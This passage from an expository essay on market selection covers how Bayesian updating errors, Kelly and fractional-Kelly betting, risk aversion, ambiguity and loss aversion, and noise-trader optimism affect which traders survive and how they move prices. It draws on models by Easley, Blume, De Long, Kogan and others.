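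Having the correct model among her candidates doesn't help a trader who updates carelessly. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian with two models, one of them correct, who makes a small random error at each step. She is equally likely to give the new observation slightly too much or slightly too little weight relative to her existing beliefs. The errors average to zero, but her beliefs never settle and her regret grows in proportion to time.

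The reason is compounding, as with the coin bettor who staked too much. If the error is 1 percent, each step multiplies the weight of past evidence by 0.99 or 1.01. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9999, so old evidence fades and her beliefs keep shifting with recent evidence.

The theorem holds for errors of any size but gives no rate, and the loss from small errors may be far too slow to notice. With errors of 1 percent, an observation typically takes about 14,000 seasons to lose half its weight, which is long enough to nearly rule out a model as wrong as Dan's.

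### Two repairs

A Bayesian trader also has trouble when the environment changes. Easley and colleagues give an example with two models, one in which the chance of a wet season is 3/4 and one in which it is 1/4. Suppose the first is true for 200 seasons and the second for the next 100. After 200 seasons, the typical odds in favor of the first model are 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. Evidence for the second model accumulates no faster than the evidence against it did, so the trader would need another 200 seasons to become undecided. Throughout the last 100, she gives a wet season a probability of at least 1/2 when the true probability is 1/4. Her loss relative to someone who knew when the change would come grows in proportion to the length of the market.

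Their first repair, a regularized form of Bayes' rule, keeps discarded models from becoming too improbable. After the update in period *t*, the trader adds 1/*t*² to every model's probability and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. By season 200, the discarded model still has a probability of about 1 in 40,000, and after the change it catches up in about 20 seasons. The additions do little harm in a stable environment because the sum of 1/*t*² is finite.

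If the environment never changes, this trader's regret stays below a constant with high probability, so she can survive even against Ada. If it goes through *n* regimes, her regret relative to someone who knew every regime in advance is of order *n* × log *T*. Both guarantees require the true model of each regime to be on her list. Easley and colleagues conclude that she survives against no-regret learners when the environment shifts. But their own theorem implies that this depends on the constants, since a rival whose regret is also logarithmic but smaller by a fixed factor would still drive her out.

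The other repair is for traders whose list may be wrong. The trader starts as a Bayesian and also tracks a paper portfolio that follows a no-regret method. If the paper portfolio gets far enough ahead of her own, she switches to the no-regret method for good. The lead required for a switch grows slightly faster than √*t*, so a run of bad luck rarely triggers one. If the truth is on her list, the chance that she switches during *T* periods is at most 1/*T*, and her expected regret stays below a constant. If it isn't, her regret grows at most slightly faster than √*T*, provided the no-regret method does at least that well by itself.

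This second guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the environment shifts, but only relative to the best single fixed strategy. She may still fall behind someone who adapts to each shift.

It also gives her money little protection. Suppose she has three equally weighted models, the best of which is Dan's 0.5, always keeps at least a tenth of her investment in each claim, and plans for 10 million seasons. Under the formula, she would switch after about 1.2 million seasons, whereas Ada would have been 99 times as rich as Dan after 228. Because regret of order √*T* grows faster than regret of order log *T*, a trader who relies on this guarantee could still vanish against Fred.

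### What the model leaves out

As in the earlier theorems, traders take prices as given, so someone who owns most of the market cannot exploit her power to move the price. The traders also all see only the same past weather. Unequal information can decide the outcome too. In a market of language-model traders in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the best-informed trader ended with at least 99.9 percent of the wealth in all five runs. The traders here also do not learn from prices. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* studies traders who naively rely on the market consensus, and finds conditions under which prices become more accurate than the most accurate trader.

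Traders in the model don't choose how much to consume, but the results carry over to equally patient traders with logarithmic utility. A difference in patience can outweigh faster learning even more easily than it outweighed accuracy. Fred's losses to Erin grow only with the logarithm of time, so if he were even slightly more patient, he would eventually drive her out.

All the results except those on shifts assume that each period is an independent draw from the same probabilities. This assumption favors Erin, because her short list helps her only if the true probabilities stay on it.

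Whether slow learners are ruined also depends on whether wealth compounds. In auctions or online retail, an algorithm's profits usually add up from period to period instead of multiplying. Easley and colleagues note that a slower learner can then keep earning a profit every period without being driven out, unless past profits limit what it can spend later.

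## What happens to cautious traders

Most of the traders discussed so far have logarithmic utility, so they stake the amount that would make their wealth grow fastest if their beliefs were right. Many people stake less because they dislike risk, distrust their own estimates or stay out of risky markets altogether. A cautious trader may know the true probabilities, choose what best suits her and still fall behind a bolder trader. Some economists therefore hold that markets select for wealth growth, not rationality. Whether a cautious trader is driven out depends largely on where the bolder trader's extra growth comes from.

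### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on a favorable bet that a gambler can repeat indefinitely. Take an even-money bet with a 0.6 chance of winning. Staking a fraction *f* of her wealth multiplies it by 1 + *f* if she wins and by 1 − *f* if she loses, so the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*)

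per bet. This is largest when *f* is 0.2. More generally, if a winning bet earns *b* times the stake and wins with probability *p*, the best fraction is (*bp* − (1 − *p*))/*b*. The Kelly bettor at the coin toss, who split his money 60 to 40 between heads and tails, was in effect staking 20 percent, because his two bets mostly cancel out.

| Stake | Average return per bet | Growth of log wealth per bet | $1 after 1,000 bets, 600 of them won |
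|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | $1 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.0150 | $3.4 million |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 0.0201 | $560 million |
| 40% | 8% | −0.0024 | 9 cents |

Anyone who stakes more than about 39 percent goes broke in the long run, despite the higher average return. Leo Breiman developed the theory further in 1961. Beygelzimer and colleagues summarize the results as showing that, given enough bets, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who follows another rule.

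Iris stakes 10 percent of her wealth on each bet, half the Kelly amount, and her wealth grows about three quarters as fast as a Kelly bettor's. If the two start with equal wealth, after 1,000 typical bets she has less than 1 percent of their combined wealth, but she is more than three million times as rich as when she began. After only 100 bets, she still has about a 30 percent chance of being ahead.

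Iris's choice is rational. Someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 (logarithmic utility has 1) would maximize her expected utility by staking 10.1 percent. But a man who always stakes 15 percent because 15 is his lucky number gains an average of 0.0188 in log wealth per bet, so he outgrows her too. His stake is closer to Kelly's, and at fixed odds only that determines who ends up with the larger share.

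### Half-Kelly traders in a market

The bookmaker's odds never change, so the Kelly bettor's advantage over Iris never shrinks. It does shrink if traders set the price themselves.

Suppose Iris joins Ada and Dan in the weather market. Iris and Ada both know that 60 percent of seasons are wet, while Dan believes that half are. Ada and Dan follow the Kelly rule, each using their own belief. If a wet claim costs *q*, which is less than 0.6 while Dan has any money, Ada stakes a fraction (0.6 − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of her investment on wet weather. Iris stakes half of that fraction, which is

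½ × (0.6 − *q*)/(1 − *q*) = (*p*′ − *q*)/(1 − *q*), where *p*′ = ½ × 0.6 + ½ × *q*

Iris therefore trades exactly like a Kelly bettor whose belief is halfway between her own and the market price. Beygelzimer and colleagues derived the general result for any fraction, and they argue that it justifies fractional betting better than nervousness does. Someone who has watched 50 seasons, and thinks the price reflects another 50 seasons of other people's experience, should weight her own belief and the price equally, which makes her a half-Kelly trader.

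It also means that Iris survives. In any season, Ada's wealth share is multiplied by some factor *R*, which is 0.6/*q* if the season is wet and 0.4/(1 − *q*) if it is dry. Iris's share is multiplied by the average of 1 and *R*, as if she kept half of her money in a riskless portfolio and gave the other half to Ada to invest. The average of 1 and *R* is never less than the square root of *R*. Multiplying over all the seasons so far gives

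Iris's share now ÷ her initial share ≥ √(Ada's share now ÷ her initial share)

Ada's share does not go to zero, because nobody has more accurate beliefs than she does and all three traders are equally patient. So Iris's share can't go to zero either. The same argument, with a tenth root in place of the square root, works for a trader who stakes a tenth of the Kelly amount.

If the three start with equal wealth, Iris will have at least 43 percent of the total once Dan has lost all his money. Her wealth falls slightly relative to Ada's while Dan's mistake keeps the price below the true probability of 0.6, and this relative decline stops as the price approaches 0.6. Ada's extra growth came entirely from Dan's error, so it ends when he has no money left.

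Iris can also drive Dan out without Ada. While Dan holds nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.50 and Iris's log wealth share grows by 0.0150 per season, as it did at the coin toss. Once Iris holds nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.60 and Dan's log wealth share falls by 0.0201 per season, as fast as it would against Ada. Caution slows Iris down when she is poor, but she still eliminates Dan, a bolder trader with worse beliefs.

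However, Iris's influence on the price is smaller than her wealth share. The price is an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth times the fraction of the Kelly stake she uses. If Iris and Dan are equally rich, the price is 0.533, but it would be 0.55 if Ada took Iris's place.

Caution can help even when neither trader's belief is right. When Dan traded with Carl, who believes 0.70, Carl vanished and the price went to 0.50. Suppose instead that both are half-Kelly traders. If Dan gets so rich that the price is close to 0.50, Carl trades as if he believed 0.60, the true probability, and his share of the wealth recovers. If Carl gets rich and the price approaches 0.70, the same thing happens to Dan. Neither vanishes, and the price keeps moving back toward 0.60.

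Beygelzimer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they simulated 100 traders with different fixed beliefs who all staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. After 150 rounds, wealth was spread across the beliefs much more evenly than a Bayesian statistician's confidence would have been. The price also stayed more volatile than the overall frequency of the event. The price closely followed an average of past outcomes in which each round counted 4 percent less than the one after it. Old evidence therefore loses its influence on the price in a market of very cautious traders, which makes the price noisier if the true probability is constant.

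### When harvests vary

Total consumption in the weather market is the same in wet and dry seasons. A trader who buys equal numbers of wet and dry claims therefore takes no risk. She also owns the same fraction of total consumption in either season, so her wealth share stays constant. If harvests vary with the weather, no portfolio can both avoid risk and keep her wealth share constant. Economists call this variation in total consumption "aggregate risk". Somebody has to bear it, and traders who bear more than their share usually get paid for it.

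This is how a rational trader with correct beliefs can lose everything in a market like the one in Blume and Easley's 1992 model, where traders save a fixed fraction of their wealth. Suppose that a wet season yields 200 units and a dry one 100, so there are 200 wet claims and 100 dry ones. Joan knows that the chance of a wet season is 0.6 and has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2. Each season she chooses the portfolio that maximizes her expected utility one season ahead. Kit optimizes nothing and always puts 59 percent of his money into wet claims. Both invest 95 percent of their wealth. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

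A trader who accounts for 10 percent of all spending on wet claims gets 10 percent of the harvest if the season is wet. Wealth shares therefore depend on how each trader divides her money between the two kinds of claim, and a 60 to 40 split still makes wealth grow fastest.

If Joan owns nearly everything, she has twice as much after a wet season as after a dry one. With her degree of risk aversion, an extra unit is then worth four times as much to her after a dry season. She bids up the price of dry claims until she is spending only 43 percent of her money on wet ones. Kit's 59 percent is much closer to 60, so his log wealth relative to hers grows by 0.059 per season. If Kit owns nearly everything, dry claims are cheaper and Joan puts 51 percent of her money into wet ones, but her log wealth relative to his still falls by 0.016 per season. In effect, she keeps buying overpriced insurance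 against dry seasons from Kit. Her share of total wealth goes to zero, and so does her wealth, because the total is bounded.

An observer might take Kit for a trader with logarithmic utility who is slightly wrong about the weather. Kit, who is inaccurate, therefore drives out Joan, who is accurate and saves at the same rate. As Blume and Easley put it, rationality does not guarantee the fastest growth of wealth share, even among traders who save equally. But the result depends on fixed saving. When equally patient traders can choose how much to save and total consumption is bounded, the survival index does not depend on risk aversion, and a complete market would eliminate Kit but not Joan.

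### Investing by expected payoffs

Real shares pay off in more than one situation, and traders usually can't bet on each event separately. Evolutionary finance studies which investment rules win in such markets, regardless of whether the rules maximize anyone's utility.

In *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (2002), Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues considered a rule that generalizes Kelly's. An investor divides her money among assets in proportion to the share of total payoffs she can expect from each, given the current state of the world. If one company should pay 30 percent of all dividends on average and another 70 percent, she puts 30 percent of her money into the first and the rest into the second. She doesn't need to look at prices. In a market for wet and dry claims, this means putting 60 percent into wet claims, as Ada does.

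They proved that an investor who follows this rule eventually accumulates all the wealth, whether or not the market is complete, unless her portfolio becomes too similar to the market portfolio. The market portfolio contains the same fraction of every asset, as an index fund does. Her share of the wealth approaches one exponentially fast if and only if her portfolio differs from the market portfolio by more than some fixed amount in a positive fraction of all periods.

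The exception matters to cautious investors because someone who owns 3 percent of every asset receives 3 percent of all payoffs, so she keeps her share indefinitely, whatever her rivals do. Joan could have protected herself against Kit this way without forecasting the weather, but the market portfolio was too risky for her. Copying the market therefore suits an investor who is merely unsure which assets are best, but not one who wants less risk than the market as a whole carries.

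Their model has no consumption or borrowing, and its assets last only one period. *Survival of the Fittest on Wall Street* (Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2004) simulated a market for long-lived shares, using the dividends of companies in the Dow Jones index. Each competing rule kept a fixed proportion of its money in each share. One was the expected-dividend rule, and another divided money equally among the shares. Others came from standard portfolio theory and from prospect theory (a psychological account of how people evaluate gains and losses).

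The expected-dividend rule took over in every run. When all rules started with equal wealth, its share doubled within 8 periods and took another 50 to double again. The simulation also included the portfolio that grows fastest for a given series of returns. This portfolio would have won if trading had no effect on prices, but it was not the best once the rules' own trades moved them. Investors therefore can't find the winning rule just by calculating which portfolio would have grown fastest at past prices. The mean-variance rule, which textbooks present as rational because it weighs average return against risk, could do very badly against equal division.

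### Traders who distrust the odds

Some people avoid bets because they don't know the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose Lena knows only that the chance of a wet season is between 0.5 and 0.7, and judges every portfolio by the worst probability in that range. If a wet claim costs 0.58, buying it looks bad to her because the chance might be 0.5. Betting on dry weather looks bad too, because the chance of a wet season might be 0.7. At any price between 0.5 and 0.7, she prefers a portfolio that pays the same in both kinds of weather.

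In the original weather market, where the total is constant, Lena therefore survives without affecting the price, like the traders in Scott Condie's model from the first section. But according to Blume and Easley, Condie showed that in markets with aggregate risk, ambiguity-averse traders vanish if the true probability lies strictly inside the range they consider possible and the market includes an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs.

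Lena can lose in two ways. If she holds a riskless portfolio, the other trader collects the reward for bearing the aggregate risk and drives her out. If she bears some of the risk, she has more to consume after wet seasons, so her worst case is the lowest chance of wet weather in her range. She then behaves like Dan, who believes the chance is 0.5, and vanishes as he does. If her range had been 0.6 to 0.8, the worst case would have been the truth, and she would have traded like someone with correct beliefs. This is why the result that she vanishes requires the truth to lie strictly inside her range.

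Blume and Easley conclude that these traders have no effect on prices in the long run, whether or not they survive. If so, ambiguity aversion can explain odd market prices only in the short run, or in markets without accurate expected-utility traders. But Condie's result concerns one model of ambiguity aversion, in which traders consider only the worst case. Ani Guerdjikova and Emanuela Sciubba published a contrary result in 2015, so markets may not eliminate all ambiguity-averse traders.

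### Traders who hate losses

Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang simulated a market with two investors who have correct beliefs and trade a riskless bond and a stock. The stock pays out the economy's total consumption, which grows by about 6 percent or shrinks by about 2 percent each year with equal probability.

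One investor cares only about consumption. The other also cares directly about whether his stocks do better or worse than the bond, and feels a shortfall 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain, a figure estimated by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Unless he owns most of the wealth, he usually holds no stocks, because even a small holding exposes him to painful losses.

The table shows what happens on a typical path if he starts with half the wealth. The stock premium is the average extra return on stocks over bonds, expressed as a multiple of what it would be without loss-averse investors.

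| Years | His share, if both have risk aversion 1 | Stock premium | His share, if both have risk aversion 3 | Stock premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 times | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 50 | 45% | 1.8 times | 40% | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 41% | 1.7 times | 29% | 1.4 times |
| 1,000 | 13% | 1.1 times | 0.8% | 1.0 times |

He gets richer even as he loses share. The economy typically grows about sixfold in a century, so with 41 percent of the total he is about five times as rich as when he started. Chance also matters a great deal. In the case with risk aversion 1, he has a 5 percent chance of holding more than 69 percent of the wealth after 100 years.

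A loss-averse investor's effect on prices can disappear much faster than his wealth. In one case, he starts with 90 percent of the wealth and feels losses three times as strongly as gains. The stock premium falls from seven times what it would be without him to about three and a half times after 50 years. A fairly small drop in his share of the wealth is enough to make him leave the stock market, and the other investor then determines the premium.

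Easley and Yang attribute the loss-averse investor's decline to his distance from logarithmic utility. They tested this with an investor who also cares directly about gains and losses but feels them equally strongly. If both he and his rival have a risk aversion of 3, which is more cautious than logarithmic utility, this extra concern makes him bolder and brings him closer to logarithmic utility. His typical share of wealth rises to 52 percent after 100 years and 67 percent after 1,000. So a change in preferences unrelated to accuracy can help or hurt a trader, depending on how cautious he was to begin with.

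Differences in saving easily reverse the result. A loss-averse investor with a discount factor of 0.98 comes to dominate a less patient rival with a factor of 0.96. He can also dominate if he is somewhat more willing than his rival to postpone consumption in return for interest. The model separates this willingness from dislike of risk by using recursive preferences. Borovička (2013) found in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* that such preferences can also let inaccurate traders survive or even dominate. Easley and Yang rely on numerical solutions and assume that an equilibrium exists, so their results are less secure than the theorems about complete markets. But the conclusion that loss-averse investors vanish requires them to be almost exactly as patient as everyone else, and nobody has good evidence that they are.

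### Traders who stay out of the stock market

The most cautious investor holds no stocks at any price. *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities* (Kwon and Larsen, 2025) studies two traders, one who can hold stocks and one who can only lend at interest. If they are equally patient, the lender's share of consumption goes to zero.

Prices do respond in this model. When the stockholder is poor, he has to bear the whole economy's risk with borrowed money, and the reward for doing so becomes large enough that he always avoids extinction. The reward shrinks as he grows richer, but unlike Ada's profit from Dan's mistakes, it never falls to zero, because somebody still has to bear the risk. The lender earns none of this reward, so she keeps falling behind.

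A cautious trader may consume a substantial amount even as her share of total dividends shrinks toward zero. Kwon and Larsen point out that this can happen if dividends grow fast enough relative to their volatility, because total dividends then increase without limit.

The lender can also survive by being more patient. Let *γ* be the traders' coefficient of relative risk aversion, which has to be below 1 in this model, and *σ* the yearly volatility of total dividends. Kwon and Larsen prove that both traders survive if her yearly discount rate is lower than his by between *γ*²*σ*²/2 and *γσ*²/2, provided their other conditions hold. With a risk aversion of 0.5 and a volatility of 4 percent, a difference of 0.03 percentage points is enough, which is far too small to measure in real people. The theorem doesn't cover larger differences. It also doesn't cover traders with a *γ* above 1, and most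 economists believe that real investors are that risk-averse.

### Saving more to make up for caution

Patience can make up for caution in the simpler examples too, but how much patience a trader needs depends on aggregate risk and on whether prices change with the distribution of wealth among traders.

At the coin toss, Iris loses 0.0051 per bet in log wealth relative to a Kelly bettor, however rich either of them is. If they both spend part of their wealth between bets, she keeps pace with him only if the fraction she keeps is about 0.5 percent larger than his. With fixed odds, her share of the wealth goes to zero if she keeps slightly less than this, and his does if she keeps slightly more.

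In the weather market with constant harvests, Iris can survive without saving more than Ada, because the price adjusts until taking more risk brings no gain.

Joan's market has both aggregate risk and prices that respond. She loses 0.016 per season to Kit when she is poor and 0.059 when she is rich. If she invests 97 percent of her wealth and Kit still invests 95, the extra saving gains her 0.021 per season. That is enough to recover when she is poor but not enough to offset her loss when she is rich, so they both survive. She needs to invest at least 96.6 percent to stay in the market. Even if she consumed almost nothing, her extra saving would add only about 0.051 per season, less than the 0.059 she loses when rich, so she could never drive Kit out.

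## The case that overconfident traders survive or still move prices

Joan lost to Kit because she took too little risk. An overconfident trader takes too much, and since markets often pay people for bearing risk, his mistake may make him richer. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann built two models of this idea. Later work found that a trader can influence prices even after losing nearly all his wealth to others.

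### Risk that noise traders create

Betting against noise traders is risky, as De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) pointed out in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. The usual argument against noise traders depends on such bets. If noise traders push an asset below its value, an accurate trader can buy it and wait for the price to recover. But the noise traders may be even more pessimistic next year, and if he has to sell then, he loses money even though he was right about the value. If he dislikes risk and can't wait long, he will bet only a modest amount.

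The model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend forever. People can always exchange the safe asset for one unit of consumption, so its price is always 1. The other asset exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on demand. People buy assets when young and sell them to the next generation when old. Accurate investors know the distribution of next period's price, while noise traders misjudge its average by an amount that varies randomly across generations. The second asset is risky only because nobody knows how optimistic the next generation of noise traders will be.

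On average, the noise traders' return exceeds the accurate investors' by

*m* − (1 + *r*)² × (*m*² + *s*²) ÷ (*ans*²)

Here *m* is the noise traders' average overestimate of the price, *s* is its standard deviation, *n* is their share of the population, *r* is the dividend and *a* measures everyone's risk aversion.

Two effects help the noise traders. If they are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset and collect more of the reward for its risk. Their changing moods also discourage accurate investors from holding the asset, which keeps its price low and the reward for holding it high. Two other effects hurt them. Their own demand raises the price they pay, and they tend to buy high and sell low because they buy most when other noise traders are buying too.

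For example, let *r* be 1 (one period is a generation), *n* 0.5, *s* 0.2 and *a* 100. Noise traders then earn more than accurate investors if their average overestimate is between 0.10 and 0.40. Below that range, they hold too little of the risky asset to make up for their bad timing. Above it, their buying raises the price so much that the reward for holding the asset is too small. If the average overestimate is 0.25, the risky asset costs 0.875 on average, although it pays the same dividends as the safe asset, which costs 1. A typical noise trader holds three times as much of the risky asset as an accurate investor and earns 0.045 more.

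The example needs an implausibly high level of risk aversion. If *ans* is below 2(1 + *r*)², noise traders earn no extra return, however optimistic they are. Much less risk aversion is needed if dividends are also uncertain. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for the dividend, noise traders with the same average overestimate earn an extra return even if *a* is only 2.5. But they then earn most of it by bearing risk that somebody has to bear.

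Noise traders earn higher returns but take so much extra risk that their true expected utility is lower. De Long and colleagues also warned that such traders might end up poor "virtually for certain" despite their high average wealth. Their model can't rule this out, because each generation starts with new income and the proportion of noise traders is fixed. Blume and Easley therefore say that the model cannot answer the survival question.

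De Long and colleagues tried to get around this by letting newcomers copy whichever strategy had recently done better. If dividends are certain and newcomers compare returns, the outcome depends on the starting proportion of noise traders. In the example with an overestimate of 0.25, noise traders tend to multiply if they start above 41 percent of the population and to die out if they start below it. If dividends are uncertain, they never come close to disappearing for good. But if newcomers compare utility, which takes account of risk, the proportion of noise traders shrinks toward zero. De Long and colleagues find it more plausible that people copy high returns, since many investors attribute to skill what is really a reward for taking risk. This may well be true, but showing why people copy noise traders doesn't explain why noise traders keep their money.

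Their explanation of prices doesn't depend on noise traders surviving, provided new ones keep arriving. They applied it to closed-end funds, which hold a portfolio of shares and often sell for less than the portfolio is worth. A buyer can't be sure of profiting from the discount, because it may be wider when he wants to sell. They note that Burton Malkiel's investment guide recommended these funds in 1973, when discounts were 20 to 30 percent. A later edition dropped the advice after discounts narrowed, and the next restored it after they widened again.

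### A group that gains while its members fail

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders whose wealth can accumulate. These traders misjudge how much returns vary, take excessive risk and have no effect on prices. In the model, they can come to hold a high share of total wealth with probability close to one, even though they consume more than accurate investors.

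Part of the argument is that most noise traders fall behind, but a few get rich so quickly that the group's total share of wealth rises. Blume and Easley tested this reasoning in a model economy where each trader bets on a separate coin and a correct bet pays 2 per unit staked.

Suppose each coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A million bold bettors put 90 percent of their money on heads and the rest on tails, and a million careful ones put 60 percent on heads, like the two men at the coin toss in the first section. Everyone starts with $1. The bold bettors again have the higher average return, 16 percent per toss against 4, but the logarithm of their wealth changes on average by

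0.6 × ln 1.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.2 = −0.291

The change for the careful bettors is 0.020. The table's third column shows the bold group's share if each group were infinitely large, so that its total wealth grew at exactly its average return. The last column shows the estimated median outcome with a million people in each group.

| Tosses | Typical bold bettor has | Bold group's share, infinite groups | Bold group's share, a million in each |
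|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 cents | 75% | 75% |
| 50 | 0.00005 cents | 99.6% | about 99% |
| 100 | practically nothing | 99.998% | about 94% |
| 200 | practically nothing | almost 100% | under 0.1% |

The group does well at first because its average return depends on people who toss about 93 percent heads. Among a million people, many get 9 or 10 heads in 10 tosses. But the chance of 93 or more heads in 100 is less than one in a trillion, so almost certainly nobody in the group is that lucky. The group's total then depends on its luckiest members, whose proportion of heads falls toward 60 percent as the tosses continue.

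The bold group usually falls behind for good after about 130 tosses. A larger group lasts only a little longer. Even with eight billion people on each side, the bold group would fall behind after about 250 tosses.

To prove that any finite group of bold bettors eventually loses, Blume and Easley pair each bold bettor with a careful one. In every pair, the ratio of the bold bettor's wealth to the careful one's goes to zero with probability one. Since there are finitely many pairs, for any fraction, such as a thousandth, there is a time after which every bold bettor has less than that fraction of his partner's wealth. The group's share of wealth therefore goes to zero.

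Taking the number of traders to infinity before letting time run gives the opposite answer. Each toss then has an unlimited number of lucky traders, and the bold group's share of wealth goes to one. Blume and Easley call this a mathematical artifact, because real markets have a finite number of traders. They are right about how the process ends, but the table shows that the bold group can hold nearly all the wealth for a long time first. Anyone who looked only at group totals after 50 tosses would conclude that overconfidence is profitable.

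This reply also doesn't address part of the case for noise traders. Bold bettors who put 90 percent on heads stake far more than the Kelly rule recommends. But a trader who would otherwise take less risk than the rule recommends may come closer to it by overestimating returns. His own wealth then grows faster, and this gain doesn't depend on a lucky minority. The 1991 model takes prices as given, so it can't show whether the advantage lasts when traders set prices themselves.

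### When nobody consumes until the end

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models a complete market in which prices respond to trading. A stock pays a single dividend on a fixed final date, and the traders care only about what they can consume on that date. Until then, news moves the dividend's expected value, with a volatility of *σ* per year. Milo knows the dividend's true growth rate. Nora misjudges it by *ησ*² per year, so she is an optimist if *η* is positive and a pessimist if it is negative. Each starts with half of the stock, and they have the same coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*, which is at least 1.

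For each year that the market lasts, the logarithm of Nora's final consumption relative to Milo's rises on average by

(*σ*²/*γ*) × [(*γ* − 1)*η* − *η*²/2]

The first term in the square brackets is her gain from bearing more of the risk in the dividend. The second, multiplied by *σ*², is her relative entropy, which is her loss from being wrong. The gain exceeds the loss when *η* is between 0 and 2(*γ* − 1). In that range, Nora ends up with practically everything if the market lasts long enough, and Milo's share goes to zero although he is right. Outside that range, her share goes to zero. A pessimist always loses because she is wrong and also bears less risk. With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), the gain disappears, so any error drives her share to zero.

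Suppose *γ* is 3 and *σ* is 18 percent, the volatility that Kogan and colleagues use in their charts. Nora beats Milo if she overestimates annual growth by any amount up to 13 percentage points. She does best at 6.5 points, where her optimism exactly offsets her caution. If she owned the whole market, she would then price risk like someone with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs. But the range shrinks in proportion to the square of the volatility. At 4 percent volatility, an overestimate of more than 0.64 points ruins her.

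Kogan and colleagues got a different answer when they repeated the kind of reasoning used in 1991, which assumes that a trader with almost no wealth has no effect on prices and checks whether her wealth would grow faster than the rest of the market's. With the same numbers, this method predicts that Nora and Milo will both survive if her overestimate is between about 8 and 39 points. In the full model, they both survive only if it is exactly 13 points, since Milo vanishes if it is smaller and Nora vanishes if it is larger. The method therefore overstates the survival of strong optimists, and also that of the accurate trader when he faces a milder optimist.

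A trader can lose share in this market without getting poorer. In their charts, the dividend grows by 12 percent a year. When Nora overestimates growth by 6.5 percentage points, Milo's share shrinks toward zero, yet each extra year before the final date still adds about 8 percent to what he can typically expect to consume. Pessimists who underestimate growth by less than about 9 points also consume more the longer the market lasts. Nora's consumption goes to zero only if she underestimates growth by more than that or overestimates it by more than about 22 points.

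### Moving prices with almost no money

In the weather market, a trader with 1 percent of the wealth can't move a price by more than a percentage point or so, because the price is an average of probabilities, which all lie between 0 and 1. But traders can disagree far more than this about what an asset is worth. A later version of *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) uses a one-period example to show how much a trader with little wealth can move the price when they do.

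A stock pays a dividend between 0 and 1, with larger dividends proportionally more likely, and the dividend is all there is to consume. Traders with logarithmic utility price the stock at 0.50, measured in riskless bonds that pay 1 each. A noise trader then enters the market. He wants 99.9 percent of the dividend if it falls below 0.001, which has a one in a million chance of happening, and a tiny fixed amount otherwise. By the paper's formulas, this position costs him about 0.3 percent of total wealth and cuts the stock price to 0.249.

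His purchase would leave the other traders with almost nothing to consume in a disaster, so they value a unit of consumption in that event a thousand times as highly as before. A bond still pays in full in a disaster, while the stock pays almost nothing. Bonds therefore double in value relative to the stock, and about half of a bond's price now comes from its payoff in a disaster, which has a probability of one in a million.

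The example works only if total consumption can fall almost to zero. If the dividend could never be less than 0.1, a trader with 0.3 percent of the wealth could not lower the stock price by as much as 2 percent, whatever he bought. The example also gives no reason for the noise trader to want this bundle.

A persistent pessimist has a reason to make such bets. Suppose Nora and Milo both have logarithmic utility. Nora expects the dividend to shrink by about 1 percent a year, when it actually grows by 12 percent, so she buys claims that pay if the dividend turns out very low. As good years pass, those outcomes become less likely and her claims lose value. After 20 years on the most likely path, her wealth is 0.0056 times Milo's, but what she has left is concentrated in the worst outcomes.

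In their price formula, the price of a bond, measured in shares of the stock, is the average of the prices that Nora and Milo would each set alone, weighted by wealth. If the dividend is due in year 60, then in year 20 they still disagree about 40 years of growth, and Nora alone would give about 178 times as many shares for a bond as Milo would. Her share of wealth is only 0.0056, but 0.0056 × 178 is about 1, so her presence roughly doubles the price of a bond in shares, which halves the price of the stock.

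If the dividend is due in year 30 instead, she has the same wealth in year 20, but only ten years of disagreement remain, and the stock price is 1.5 percent lower than it would be without her. An equally mistaken optimist with the same wealth would hardly matter at either horizon. She would value bonds at close to nothing, and a value near zero with a weight of half a percent barely changes the average.

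Nora's influence eventually ends. Kogan and colleagues prove that with logarithmic utility, if the final date is far enough away, a pessimist's effect on the stock price remains large for the first 2/(2 + |*η*|) of the time until that date. Nora's *η* is −4, so her effect remains large for the first third of the time, although her wealth becomes negligible well before that third is over.

Accurate traders can also influence prices when they have almost no wealth. In the market where *γ* was 3 and Nora's moderate optimism let her take nearly all the wealth, Milo's beliefs would still affect the stock price for the first half of the time. The fixed-price method fails because it assumes that a trader with almost no wealth has no effect on prices, which can be badly wrong in these markets.

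### Errors that change direction

Nora could win as a moderate optimist only because everyone waited until the end to consume. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) studies a market in which two investors consume throughout. They are equally patient and equally risk-averse, and total consumption can grow without limit. In this market, an investor who always overestimates growth by the same amount vanishes, however risk-averse the two are. When *γ* is above 1, an optimist spends more today because she expects to be rich later, and this cancels what she gains by taking more risk.

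Majumdar also lets the inaccurate investor's error vary over time, so she may be too optimistic in some years and too pessimistic in others. Total disagreement is the sum of her squared errors, so errors in either direction increase it. Net disagreement is the sum of the signed errors, so optimism and pessimism can cancel. Her share of consumption goes to zero if and only if total disagreement grows without limit. Her influence on the price of a long-term bond depends on net disagreement up to the date the bond pays.

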